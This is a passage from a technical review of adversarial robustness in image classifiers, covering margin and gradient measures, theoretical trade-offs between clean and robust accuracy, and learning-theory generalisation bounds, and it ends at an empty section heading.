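Mouton and colleagues suspected that the nearest decision boundary usually lies in a direction unrelated to how natural images differ. The border pixels of MNIST digits, for example, are black in every training image. A boundary that an attacker can reach only by brightening those pixels does not affect ordinary test digits.

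They therefore measured margins only along directions in which the training images vary a lot. Principal component analysis finds these directions by looking for the one with the most variance, then the perpendicular one with the most remaining variance, and so on. If the rows of a matrix P are the chosen directions, the constrained margin is approximately

( f_i(x) − f_j(x) ) / ‖ ( ∇f_i(x) − ∇f_j(x) ) Pᵀ ‖

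They kept only three to eight directions for each dataset, using a rule they had chosen before looking at the competition's four test tasks. They then refined the estimate by moving the image towards the boundary in small steps, using only those directions.

Constrained margins generally predicted generalisation better than input or hidden margins did, and were competitive with the best measures of other kinds. In the earlier example of a linear classifier with weights 1 and 10, the constrained margin is about ten times the ordinary input margin.

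According to Salvatore and colleagues, Tanay and Griffin argue that decision boundaries are tilted relative to the data manifold and therefore lie close to natural images along directions of low variance. If they are right, the constrained margin predicts generalisation but leaves out the directions that attackers mostly use. This would fit Stutz and colleagues' finding that ordinary adversarial examples leave the data manifold. On this account, generalisation and robustness both depend on distances to the decision boundary, but the distances are measured in different directions.

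This evidence has limits. A few principal components give only a flat approximation of the data manifold, and the method would fail on a task whose classes differ mainly in a direction of low variance. In his doctoral thesis, *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, Mouton (2024) studied only small images and networks of at most 12 layers, and found that networks with large margins often do not have low test error.

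### Measures of the robust generalisation gap

The largest comparison of adversarially trained networks is in *Fantastic Robustness Measures* (NeurIPS 2023). Kim, Park and colleagues trained 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10 with every combination of eight settings, including the architecture, the training method, the number of attack steps during training, extra data and early stopping. They measured robustness with a ten-step PGD attack at 8/255. The robust generalisation gap ranged from 0 to 70 percentage points.

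They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two quantities order every pair of networks the same way and −1 if they order every pair in opposite ways. The table gives this correlation for ten measures computed on training images. In the first three numeric columns, a positive number means that networks with a higher value of the measure tend to have a larger gap. The second of these columns compares only networks trained with the same number of attack steps, and the third compares only networks with a similar loss on attacked training images.

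| Measure | Gap, all networks | Gap, same attack steps | Gap, similar loss under attack | Robust test accuracy, all networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability margin under attack | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| Loss under attack | −0.78 | −0.47 | −0.12 | −0.58 |
| Size of the input gradient | −0.42 | −0.31 | −0.35 | −0.17 |
| Difference between clean and attacked outputs | −0.45 | −0.15 | −0.09 | −0.45 |
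| Local Lipschitz estimate | −0.23 | −0.01 | −0.11 | −0.40 |
| Boundary thickness | −0.02 | −0.19 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| Path norm | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Product of the layers' weight norms | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Sharpness, adversarial weight changes | −0.07 | −0.22 | −0.12 | 0.18 |
| Sharpness, random weight changes | −0.36 | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.42 |

The probability margin is the predicted probability of the correct class minus the highest probability given to any other class, so it measures confidence rather than distance to the decision boundary. It correlates most strongly with the robust generalisation gap, and networks with larger margins on attacked training images tend to have larger gaps. Kim and colleagues conclude that enlarging the margin beyond a certain point harms robust generalisation.

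Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because the gap cannot exceed robust accuracy on the training images, so a network with no robustness has a gap of zero. But the correlation is still 0.76 among networks whose loss under attack is at most 1.5, which excludes most of the fragile ones. Robust overfitting is a plausible reason, since long training makes a network more confident on attacked training images and also widens the gap. In that case, the large margin is a symptom of overfitting and not necessarily harmful itself. The last column shows that larger margins also go with higher robust accuracy on test images, so a small gap is not a sign of a good network.

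Among networks with a similar loss under attack, the size of the input gradient keeps the strongest correlation of the measures in the table, and larger gradients go with smaller gaps. This seems to be the reverse of Novak and colleagues' finding that lower sensitivity went with better generalisation, but they compared perfectly fitted networks on test images. The gradients here come from training images, where they tend to be small in a network that has overfitted. Still, a measure is a weak candidate for a common cause if the sign of its correlation depends on such choices.

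Several other measures lose most of their correlation with the gap once the number of attack steps is fixed. These include the difference between clean and attacked outputs, the local Lipschitz estimate and sharpness under random weight changes. The last two predict robust accuracy better than they predict the gap. The sharpness result helps reconcile this study with Stutz and colleagues' work on flatness, because flatter networks here have higher robust accuracy but not smaller gaps.

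Holding a setting constant can also reveal a relation. The correlation for the product of weight norms doubles to 0.37 when all the networks have the same architecture, because wide networks have larger norms whether or not they generalise well. Boundary thickness, an extended version of the margin, correlates strongly with the gap after plain adversarial training but not after TRADES or MART.

When only one setting varies, the correlations differ greatly between comparisons. If that setting has two values, each comparison contains just two networks, so its correlation must be 1 or −1. Among pairs that differ only in attack steps, the average correlation for the input gradient is −0.62, so the network with the larger gradient had the smaller gap in about 81% of pairs. This tendency is useful, but it doesn't reliably predict the result for a particular pair.

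Kim and colleagues repeated the analysis on more than 100 RobustBench models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The loss, the probability margin and the input gradient again correlated with the gap on all three datasets. Path norm, which measures the size of the weights along all paths through a network, had correlations with the gap below 0.1 on both CIFAR datasets. Among CIFAR-100 models with the same architecture, its correlation reached 0.55.

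### Loss and gradients along an attack

One could also look for signs of robustness in how an attack proceeds. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded every step of 20-step PGD attacks on three small convolutional networks trained on Fashion-MNIST. One network had standard training, and the other two had adversarial training with L∞ budgets of 0.1 and 0.2.

| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD, budget 0.1 | PGD, budget 0.2 |
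|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.61% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Adversarial, 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

The average loss rose similarly in both adversarially trained networks, ending at 0.388 in one and 0.440 in the other. This is as expected, because the loss curves come from attacks with a budget of 0.1, at which the two networks are almost equally robust. Durgule concludes that one cannot tell from loss curves how robust a network is, but does so by comparing these curves with the 60-point difference in robust accuracy at a budget of 0.2.

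The result for gradient direction is more informative. At the first step of the attack, the average cosine similarity between successive gradients was 0.758 in the network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 in the one trained at 0.2. Two networks with nearly equal robust accuracy at this budget can therefore have very different local geometry. Durgule found that the number of steps before the label changes separated the networks best. That number is almost a direct measure of robustness, because an image counts as robust under that attack if its label does not change within 20 steps.

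### The dimension of a network's classes

Salvatore and colleagues propose a more global measure. They consider all the inputs that a network assigns to a given class with probability above 0.9, whether or not a person would recognise them. To sample this set, they start from an image of random noise and adjust its pixels until the class probability passes 0.9.

They then estimate how many dimensions the samples occupy. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the samples along their principal components, the participation ratio is

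(Σ λ_k)² / Σ λ_k²

The participation ratio equals 10 if the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others. For a standard WideResNet on CIFAR-10, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for natural images of a single class. A second method, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for natural images. On ImageNet, the participation ratio was over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528 for a standard ResNet-50 and about 20 for natural images. CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, gave similar results, even for a caption of random letters.

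Salvatore and colleagues argue that such a set fills so much of the input space that every image lies close to every class. They illustrate this with an ellipsoid of dimension d, placed at random in a space of D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d)/6 + ( max{ 0, √(d/6) − R } )²

Here R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term is the distance in directions in which the ellipsoid does not extend. Each such direction contributes 1/6, the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. The second term is the distance that remains in the ellipsoid's own directions if the ellipsoid is too small to reach the point.

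In simulations with D = 3,072, the squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 at full dimension. The formula treats the ellipsoid as a sphere, so it is inaccurate at high dimensions, giving about 11 at full dimension for the same radii. Even the closest ellipsoids are too far away to account for adversarial examples by themselves. A squared distance of 50 is a length of about 7, whereas changing every value by 8/255 gives a length of only 1.74. The model explains why more dimensions bring a set closer, but not why it gets so close in real networks.

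### The correlation across 18 networks

If the account is right, more robust networks should have class sets of lower dimension. Salvatore and colleagues tested 18 CIFAR-10 networks, with robust accuracies from 0% to over 70%, and found that dimension fell as robust accuracy rose. The participation ratio was about 250 in the most robust networks, far above the value of 10 for natural images. As dimension fell, the squared distance from random noise to the class set rose from near zero to about 600. For the few classes with the lowest dimension, the samples began to look like horses, dogs or deer.

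A sample of 18 networks is enough to establish the direction of a strong correlation but not its size. If the measured correlation were −0.8, for instance, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.92 to −0.53, even if the networks were independent. Many of them share architectures, extra data and training recipes, so they are not independent. None was trained to reduce the dimension, so adversarial training may lower the dimension and raise robustness separately.

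The sampling method may also produce part of the correlation. If a tiny change to random noise is enough for a network to assign it to a class, the finished samples are still almost pure noise, which varies in every direction. Their high dimension then reflects how easy the network is to fool. A 90% confidence threshold is also much harder for robust networks to reach, because they typically give correctly classified test images a probability of 60% to 70%, whereas standard networks often exceed 95%.

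High dimension also does not rule out robustness. One of the 18 networks had 43.21% robust accuracy, yet its participation ratios ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs. A stronger test would lower the dimension directly, without training on attacks, and then measure robust accuracy.

The dimension of a network's class sets explains generalisation poorly. The standard WideResNet classifies 94.78% of clean test images correctly even though its class sets have almost full dimension. Test images occupy so little of the input space that a network can classify nearly all of them correctly while assigning confident labels to noise almost everywhere else.

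## Constructed data distributions in which the trade-off can be calculated

Nobody knows the true distribution of photographs, so measurements on trained networks cannot show the best combination of clean and robust accuracy that any classifier could reach. Theorists therefore construct distributions simple enough to calculate it. One such distribution is enough to prove that accuracy and robustness can conflict, but whether they conflict for photographs depends on whether photographs share the property that causes the conflict.

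### One strong feature and many weak ones

The best-known example comes from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has d + 1 features:

- The strong feature equals y with probability p = 0.95 and −y otherwise.
- Each of the d weak features is a normally distributed number with mean ηy and variance 1, where η = 3/√d.

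With d = 10,000, η is 0.03, and a single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time. The average of the weak features also has mean ηy, but its standard deviation is only 1/√d, or 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero on the correct side. A classifier that predicts the sign of this average is right 99.87% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong feature alone.

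An attacker who may change every feature by up to ε = 2η, which is 0.06 here, can shift each weak feature by 2η against the label. This changes the feature's mean from ηy to −ηy. The average of the weak features then typically lies three standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, and accuracy falls to 0.13%. The attacker can't alter the sign of the strong feature, because that would take a change of at least 1. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

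The training method determines which of these classifiers a learner finds. Tsipras and colleagues prove this for a slightly larger η, at least 4/√d, using a support vector machine, which is a linear classifier trained to separate the classes by a margin. Standard training gives more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training gives the weak features no weight, because under attack they point to the wrong class on average, and both accuracies then equal p.

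### The cap on robust accuracy

No other classifier can escape this conflict. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if a classifier has clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy against a budget of 2η or more is at most

p/(1 − p) · δ

For p = 0.95 the cap is 19δ, so each extra percentage point of clean accuracy above 95% lowers it by 19 points.

| Clean accuracy, at least | Robust accuracy, at most |
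|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 99.9% | 1.9% |

The proof needs only the attack described above. On clean data, the weak features always come from the distribution of the true class, while the strong feature points to the true class with probability p. Let a be the probability that the classifier rejects the class to which both kinds of feature point. Let b be the probability that it sides with the strong feature when they point to different classes. Both are mistakes on clean data, so

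clean error = p·a + (1 − p)·b ≤ δ

The attack makes the weak features look as if they came from the wrong class. With probability p, the strong feature is right and now contradicts the weak ones, so the classifier is correct only if it sides with the strong feature, which has probability b. With probability 1 − p, everything points to the wrong class, and the classifier is correct only if it rejects that class, which has probability a. Therefore

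robust accuracy ≤ p·b + (1 − p)·a

Multiplying the inequality for clean error by p/(1 − p) gives

p·b + p²/(1 − p) · a ≤ p/(1 − p) · δ

Since p is at least one half, p²/(1 − p) is at least 1 − p. The left side is therefore at least as large as the limit on robust accuracy, which proves the theorem.

The proof assumes nothing about the classifier, so neither a larger network nor unlimited data would remove the trade-off. It requires p to be less than 1, because if the strong feature were always right, a classifier that used only that feature would be perfect on both clean and attacked inputs.

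### Whether the attack changes the true label

An adversarial example is supposed to keep its true label, but it is doubtful that this attack preserves it. After the attack, the weak features have exactly the distribution of the other class. In a typical attacked input whose strong feature still matches the original label, that feature favours the original class by 19 to 1, but the weak features favour the other class by e¹⁸ to 1. If the same input occurred in natural data, the odds would be about 3.5 million to 1 that it belonged to the other class.

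The attack changes each weak feature by 0.06, which is small compared with the feature's standard deviation of 1, but its L2 length across all the weak features is 2η√d = 6, equal to the distance between the two class centres in those features. An attack on a photograph probably does not move it all the way into another class, because the usual budgets for photographs should preserve the true label.

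Tsipras and colleagues consider a related objection, that people are both accurate and robust. They reply that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because networks use fragile patterns that people ignore. They add that even if a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, current networks may still rely on fragile patterns and so lose accuracy when trained not to use them. The second reply is plausible, and the experiments with relabelled adversarial images support it, but it concerns current networks and gives no reason to expect the same loss in better ones.

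### A milder conflict between Gaussian classes

The conflict can also be much smaller. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, considers two classes of normally distributed inputs with opposite means and the same covariance. If the features vary independently, the best classifier gives feature i the weight

μ_i / (λ_i + τ)

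where μ_i is the feature's mean in the positive class and λ_i is its variance. The number τ is zero without an attack and grows with the L2 budget. On clean data, a feature with a small mean can still get a large weight if it varies very little. Under attack, τ reduces that advantage, and the classifier relies more on features with large means.

For example, suppose one feature has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and another has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.1. With a budget of 0.5, the formula gives these results:

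| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best on clean inputs | 99.9996% | 49.8% |
| Best under attack | 99.3% | 95.4% |

Giving up 0.7 points of clean accuracy gains almost 46 points of robust accuracy. When the attack budget is a tenth as large, the classifier that is most accurate under attack loses far less than a thousandth of a point of clean accuracy. The question about true labels arises here too, because lowering the small feature of a typical input from 0.4 to −0.1 makes both classes equally likely.

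Kumano's theorem concerns linear transformers, simplified versions of the networks used in language models. The transformer receives labelled clean examples of a new task as part of its input and classifies another input without changing its weights. Kumano proves that, with enough layers and unlimited training tasks and examples, an adversarially trained transformer reaches the best possible robust accuracy on new tasks. If the directions that help separate the classes have at least two different variances, its clean accuracy stays below the best possible value, and a transformer given standard training misses the best robust accuracy. If the variances are all equal, one classifier is best on both measures.

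The theorem shows that some clean accuracy is lost but gives no lower bound on the loss. Kumano also trained more realistic six-layer transformers on two-class tasks made from photographs. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0% and raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8%. On Caltech-256, clean accuracy fell from 78.0% to 74.6%, a difference no larger than the variation between runs, while robust accuracy rose from 23.8% to 62.4%. These networks had limited data, so their losses in clean accuracy do not measure any inherent trade-off.

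### Robust classifiers that are not simple

Tsipras and colleagues checked whether real data showed the same pattern as their example by training linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens. Standard training gave weight even to pixels barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training ignored pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold set by the budget. Standard training on only the most strongly correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier. Adding more pixels raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness, as the example predicts.

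In *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, Nakkiran (2019) constructs a task in which a linear classifier shows a trade-off that a more complex one would avoid. Each of n input values equals the label, +1 or −1, with probability 0.51 and its opposite with probability 0.49. The attacker may change every value by up to 0.5.

Adding up the values gives a very accurate linear classifier. With n = 40,000, the sum is on average 800 in the correct direction, with a standard deviation of 200. Random noise of the same size as the attack hardly changes the sum because it mostly cancels out, but an attacker can shift the sum by 20,000. Rounding every value to +1 or −1 before adding makes the classifier robust, because it undoes any allowed change. A linear classifier cannot round its inputs, and Nakkiran proves that the robust error of every linear classifier stays above a fixed positive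 level however large n is.

He proves a sharper result for classifiers that add up some of the values with equal weight. For some constant γ > 0, each of them satisfies

robust error + (clean error)^γ ≥ 1

so robust error approaches 100% as clean error approaches zero. The effect is visible even with a few values. A single value is right 51% of the time with or without the attack. The sum of three values is right 51.5% of the time on clean inputs, but it survives the attack only if all three match the label, which has a probability of 13.3%.

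Rounding is easy, so the robust classifier for this task is only slightly more complex than the standard one. The difference is much larger in Nakkiran's other construction. There, the label is a function of the rest of the input that takes exponential time to compute, but one extra input value reveals the label. A standard classifier can read that value. Once an attacker erases it, a classifier has to compute the function, and any fast program does little better than guessing. This task is artificial, but it shows how a classifier can avoid a hard computation by relying on an easy, fragile clue.

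If networks are too simple to be robust, larger ones should lose less accuracy when trained against attacks, and Salman and colleagues found that wider networks do lose less. But limited capacity is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues argue in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* that deep networks can fit adversarial examples and even random labels perfectly.

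### Correct perturbed data that raises clean error

Raghunathan and colleagues study a case in which a perfect predictor exists, belongs to the class of models considered and would be learned with enough data. Their perturbations are "consistent", meaning that they do not change the probability of any label, unlike the attack in the example of Tsipras and colleagues. Even under these conditions, adding correctly labelled perturbed points to a small training set can raise the error on clean data.

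The simplest case is linear regression, which predicts a number by multiplying each input value by a weight and adding up the results. Suppose the true weights are (1, 0, 1), and the only training input is (0, 0, 1), whose correct output is 1. Many sets of weights fit this point, and the learner chooses the one with the smallest Euclidean length, (0, 0, 1). The third weight is right, the second is right although the training data doesn't determine it, and the first is off by 1.

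Now add the input (1, 1, 0), whose correct output is also 1. The shortest weights that fit both points are (0.5, 0.5, 1). The error in the first weight has halved, but the second weight is now wrong by 0.5. How much this matters depends on the data. If the input values are independent with mean zero and variances λ₁ and λ₂ in the first two positions, the average squared errors are

- λ₁ without the extra point
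- (λ₁ + λ₂)/4 with the extra point

The extra point therefore increases the error whenever λ₂ is more than three times λ₁. With λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 10, the error rises from 1 to 2.75, even though the point's label is correct.

The extra point can increase the error because the learner minimises the length of its weight vector without accounting for how much each input varies. The point fixes the sum of two weights but not how to divide it between them, and the learner splits it equally even when one input varies more than the other. Raghunathan and colleagues prove a general formula for the change in error and list conditions under which extra data never increases the error. One is that all directions have the same variance. Another is that the training points, including the perturbed ones, cover every direction. Under this second condition the learner recovers the true weights exactly, so the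 trade-off disappears with enough data.

They give a similar example with curves. The true function is a staircase, and a few training points lie roughly along a straight line through it. Standard training fits the line, which is close to the staircase everywhere. Training on perturbed points forces the curve to be flat around each training point, and the smoothest curve that does this is far from the staircase where data are scarce.

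Robust self-training fixes this by using the standard model to label the extra inputs. The robust model must then stay close to the straight line where it has no labelled data, while remaining flat around the training points. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019), which describes an earlier version of the staircase example, explains that the extra inputs need no human labels because a standard model learns the line from a few labelled points. Robust self-training removes most of the trade-off in the staircase example and all of it in the regression problem.

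The explanation fits some results on photographs. On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean error between adversarial and standard training narrowed as the number of labelled images grew. Robust self-training gave lower clean and robust error than plain adversarial training at every training set size, with the largest gains on small sets. The narrowing gap seems to conflict with the benefit Tsipras and colleagues saw from adversarial training with few images, but that benefit was weaker on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST.

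### Separated classes

Yang and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue more directly against an inherent conflict between accuracy and robustness. They measured the distances between images of different classes in common datasets and found them well above the usual perturbation budgets. If classes are separated in this way, an accurate and robust classifier must exist.

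With two classes at least 2r apart, one can define a score for any input x:

f(x) = ( distance from x to the negative class − distance from x to the positive class ) / 2r

The classifier predicts the positive class if the score is above zero. An input from the positive class has a distance of zero to its own class and at least 2r to the other, so its score is at least 1. Moving x by a length δ changes each distance by at most δ, and so changes the score by at most δ/r. A perturbation shorter than r therefore cannot bring the score to zero, and the same holds for the negative class with the signs reversed. The classifier is right on every input, robust to every budget below r, and smooth, with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r. If the closest images of different classes differed by 0.2 in the L∞ norm, it would withstand any change below 0.1, which is about three times the usual budget of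 8/255.

However, separation in a dataset does not prove separation in the distribution it came from. If we drew 50,000 inputs from Tsipras and colleagues' distribution with 10,000 weak features, any two would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, over 60 times the attacker's budget of 0.06. Yet no classifier for that distribution is both robust and more than 99% accurate. In high dimensions, random samples are far apart even when their classes overlap. The measured distances therefore show that perfect clean and robust accuracy is possible on the images in a benchmark, but they are weaker evidence about new images.

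The construction also does not show how to learn such a classifier. Computing the score requires the distance from an input to every possible image of each class, including images nobody has collected. A learner can measure distances only to its training images. This amounts to nearest-neighbour classification, which recognises photographs poorly when it compares raw pixels. Learning a better rule may take far more data than standard training does, as theorists have proved for some Gaussian classes. Kumano finds a similar difference for transformers, which in high dimensions need only one labelled example of a new task to come close to the best clean accuracy, but on the order of √d examples for robust accuracy. Nakkiran also cites work by Bubeck and colleagues on a task for which a robust classifier exists but, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn it.

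### How far adversarial training moves the boundary

When classes overlap, no classifier is perfect even on clean data. The best possible one, called the Bayes classifier, assigns every input to its more probable class. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, compare it with the best classifier under attack, when classifiers can take any form. They prove that within any bounded region the two decision boundaries are close together:

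- at most C·ε apart if the Bayes boundary is smooth
- at most C·√ε apart if it may have corners

Here ε is the perturbation budget, and C depends on the data distribution but not on ε. The proof requires the two classes to have continuous densities whose difference grows at least in proportion to the distance from the Bayes boundary. A small shift in the boundary reduces clean accuracy only slightly, because inputs near the boundary are almost equally likely to belong to either class.

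This is compatible with Kumano's theorem. In his Gaussian tasks the boundary is flat, and adversarial training tilts it slightly. For small budgets, the tilt is roughly proportional to the budget.

The example of Tsipras and colleagues does not contradict this result, because it falls outside the assumptions of Morris and colleagues. Its strong feature takes only two values and so has no continuous density. The bound on the boundary is also most informative when the perturbation budget shrinks and the distribution stays fixed, whereas the conflict in the example requires a budget of at least twice the mean of the weak features. Morris and colleagues describe the example as a conflict among linear classifiers, but the proof by Tsipras and colleagues covers every classifier.

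The guarantee may be too loose to be useful for photographs. In the smooth case, C typically grows in proportion to the number of input values. For CIFAR-10, multiplying 3,072 values by a budget of 8/255 (with pixels scaled from 0 to 1) gives about 96, so the bound is informative only if the remaining constant is very small. It is still a large improvement on an earlier bound proportional to ε^(1/(d+2)), which hardly shrinks with ε in so many dimensions.

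Morris and colleagues also prove a version for finite training sets, which assumes on the order of ε^(−Kd) samples, for a constant K between 1.5 and 3, so that the data densely fill the input space. For CIFAR-10's input dimension d and usual perturbation size ε, the sample count has more than 6,900 digits even at K = 1.5. This many samples are enough for the guarantee but may not be necessary, and a learner that exploits the structure of natural images could need far fewer.

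## Bounds from learning theory

Constructed distributions can show what the best possible classifier would achieve. Learning theorists study what a learner can guarantee from a limited number of training examples. They have asked whether a robust network must have a small generalisation gap on clean data, and whether learning a robust classifier takes more examples than learning an accurate one. The answer to both could be yes, because robustness could be hard to learn and still guarantee a small generalisation gap.

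### From robustness to a small gap

Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, gave the best-known argument that robustness limits the generalisation gap. Divide the set of all possible labelled examples into K cells, without looking at the training data. Suppose that whenever a new example falls in the same cell as a training example, the network's losses on the two differ by at most ν. If every loss lies between 0 and M, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n training examples,

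| expected loss − training loss | ≤ ν + M · √( (2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ)) / n )

The proof bounds two sources of error. Replacing a new example with a training example from the same cell changes the loss by at most ν. The share of training examples in each cell also differs from the cell's true probability, and the square-root term bounds the sum of these differences.

Adversarial robustness can satisfy the condition. Suppose no change shorter than γ alters the network's prediction on any training image. Dividing each class separately into cells narrower than γ then gives ν = 0 when the loss counts errors. A network that resists all such changes to its training images would therefore have a small generalisation gap, provided that K is small compared with n.

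The theorem bounds the gap but not the error. Even a classifier that gives every image the same label has ν = 0 with one cell per class. For two classes, 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound on its gap is 1.3 percentage points.

For images, K is too large for the bound to be useful. Cutting each of CIFAR-10's 3,072 axes in half gives 2^3072 cells, a number with 925 digits. Even these cells are too coarse, since two images in the same cell can differ by almost 0.5 in every value, about 16 times the usual perturbation budget of 8/255. With a loss of 0 or 1, the gap can never exceed 1, so a bound above 1 adds no information. With 50,000 training images, the bound is below 1 only if K is less than about 36,000, and halving just 16 axes gives 65,536 cells.

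Xu and Mannor also prove that a weaker kind of robustness is necessary and sufficient for generalisation as the training set grows. This weaker kind cannot be adversarial robustness, because networks generalise well after standard training without being adversarially robust. *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* (2024) notes that a model may generalise well even if its training algorithm does not meet Xu and Mannor's original condition.

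### Attempts to repair the bound

Zahavy, Kang and colleagues (2016), in *Ensemble Robustness and Generalization of Stochastic Deep Learning Algorithms*, tried to explain how fragile networks can generalise. Training involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the images, so repeated runs produce different networks. They require the loss to vary little within a cell only on average over these networks:

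average over networks of ( max over z in the cell of s of | loss(s) − loss(z) | ) ≤ ν̄

Here s is a training example. With probability at least 1 − δ, a network drawn from the training procedure then has a gap of at most

√( M·ν̄/δ + 2M²/(δn) )

K is missing from this formula only because ν̄ depends on the choice of cells, and a second theorem in the paper restores the √(K/n) term. Guaranteeing a small gap also requires a very small ν̄. With M = 1, δ = 0.05 and n = 50,000, ν̄ must be below 0.0005 to guarantee a gap of at most 0.1.

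Averaging over networks doesn't solve fragility either, because the formula takes the worst z separately for each network. If every run produces a network with an adversarial example near almost every image, the average is as bad as the value for a single network. Zahavy and colleagues found a strong correlation between the generalisation gap and the average sensitivity of five networks to adversarial changes. They tested small fully connected networks on MNIST and on notMNIST, a collection of letters in different fonts. Like the correlations for the Jacobian norm, this correlation suggests that sensitivity and generalisation vary together in some networks, but it doesn't make the bound informative.

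Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds*, reduced the dependence on K. Let T be the number of cells that contain at least one training example, and ζ the largest loss of the trained network on any example. They keep ν and replace the rest of Xu and Mannor's bound with

ζ · [ (√2 + 1) · √( T ln(2K/δ) / n ) + 2T ln(2K/δ) / n ]

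K now appears only inside a logarithm. If natural images lie near a low-dimensional manifold, they should occupy few cells, and T may be far smaller than K. Kawaguchi and colleagues prove that if the cells' probabilities fall off exponentially, T grows only like a power of ln n. They found that T was tiny compared with K on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and other image collections.

However, the logarithm is still large. Halving every axis gives K = 2^3072 cells, so ln(2K/δ) is about 2,133 at δ = 0.05. With 50,000 images and ζ = 1, the new expression is below 1 only if all the training images lie in one or two cells. The CIFAR-10 images must occupy at least ten, because ν is small only if images of different classes are in different cells.

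Kawaguchi and colleagues also tried coarser cells, defined by projecting each image onto three random directions. Of the resulting 100 cells, fewer than 30 contained training images. But with so few cells, the older bound can be tighter. For 29 occupied cells, 60,000 images, δ = 0.05 and losses between 0 and 1, Xu and Mannor's square-root term is about 0.05 and the new expression is about 0.16. This comparison leaves out ν, which is the same in both bounds and probably large here, since images that agree on three numbers can still be completely different.

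Robustness in Xu and Mannor's sense therefore implies a small generalisation gap, but the known bounds are too loose to explain why image classifiers generalise. They also concern only the gap on clean data. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, point out that such guarantees do not establish whether a learner can achieve low error under attack.

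### A distribution that needs more data for robustness

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that robust learning can need far more examples than standard learning. In its main model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input has d normally distributed features with mean yθ and standard deviation σ. The vector θ has length √d, so a typical feature's mean has magnitude about 1. The learner estimates the unknown θ by multiplying each training input by its label and taking the average, w. It then classifies a new input x by the sign of w · x.

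For example, suppose d = 10,000, every entry of θ is 1, σ = 5, and the attacker can change every feature by up to 0.5. The table gives accuracies calculated for typical training examples.

| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |
| 4 | over 99.9% | about 29% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | about 99.6% |

Every weight in w contains estimation error. These errors have random signs, so they mostly cancel on a clean input. But an attacker can lower the score by 0.5 times the sum of the absolute weights, and in that sum the errors add up. With one training example, the average absolute weight is about 4.1 instead of 1, so the attack lowers a typical score from 10,000 to about −10,300. More examples bring the weights closer to θ and leave less error for the attacker to exploit.

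In the general result, σ may be as large as a constant times d^(1/4). One example is then enough for 99% clean accuracy. For an L∞ budget ε that is neither very small nor above 1/4, the averaging classifier reaches 99% robust accuracy with a number of examples proportional to ε²√d. When σ is at the top of the allowed range and θ is itself random, no algorithm can do much better than 50% robust accuracy on average with fewer than a constant times

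ε²√d / ln d

examples. This holds for any classifier and any amount of computation. For a fixed budget, the number of examples thus has to grow roughly with the square root of the dimension.

The proof of this lower limit uses a single perturbation per class. After n examples, the best available estimate of θ is a vector z̄. If no entry of z̄ exceeds ε in size, the attacker can subtract z̄ from positive inputs and add it to negative ones. Given the training data, both classes then have the same distribution centred on zero, so no classifier can beat chance. The entries of z̄ grow with n until the attacker can no longer cancel them. In this model, the same perturbation works against every learning algorithm, which may explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks.

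The number of extra examples needed for robustness depends on the distribution. In Schmidt and colleagues' second model, each feature is +1 or −1 and matches the pattern of its class slightly more often than not. Linear classifiers again need on the order of √d examples to be robust, up to a logarithmic factor, but a classifier that first rounds every feature to +1 or −1 needs only one, as in Nakkiran's similar task.

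Their experiments fit this contrast. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and adding a rounding layer greatly reduced the number of training images a network needed for robustness. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. An adversarially trained network there had 47% robust accuracy on test images, about 50 points lower than on training images, while its clean test accuracy was about 87%. On SVHN, clean accuracy stopped improving with far fewer images than robust accuracy. The theorem doesn't cover real photographs, but the gains researchers later got from extra and synthetic images are consistent with it.

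### Complexity under attack

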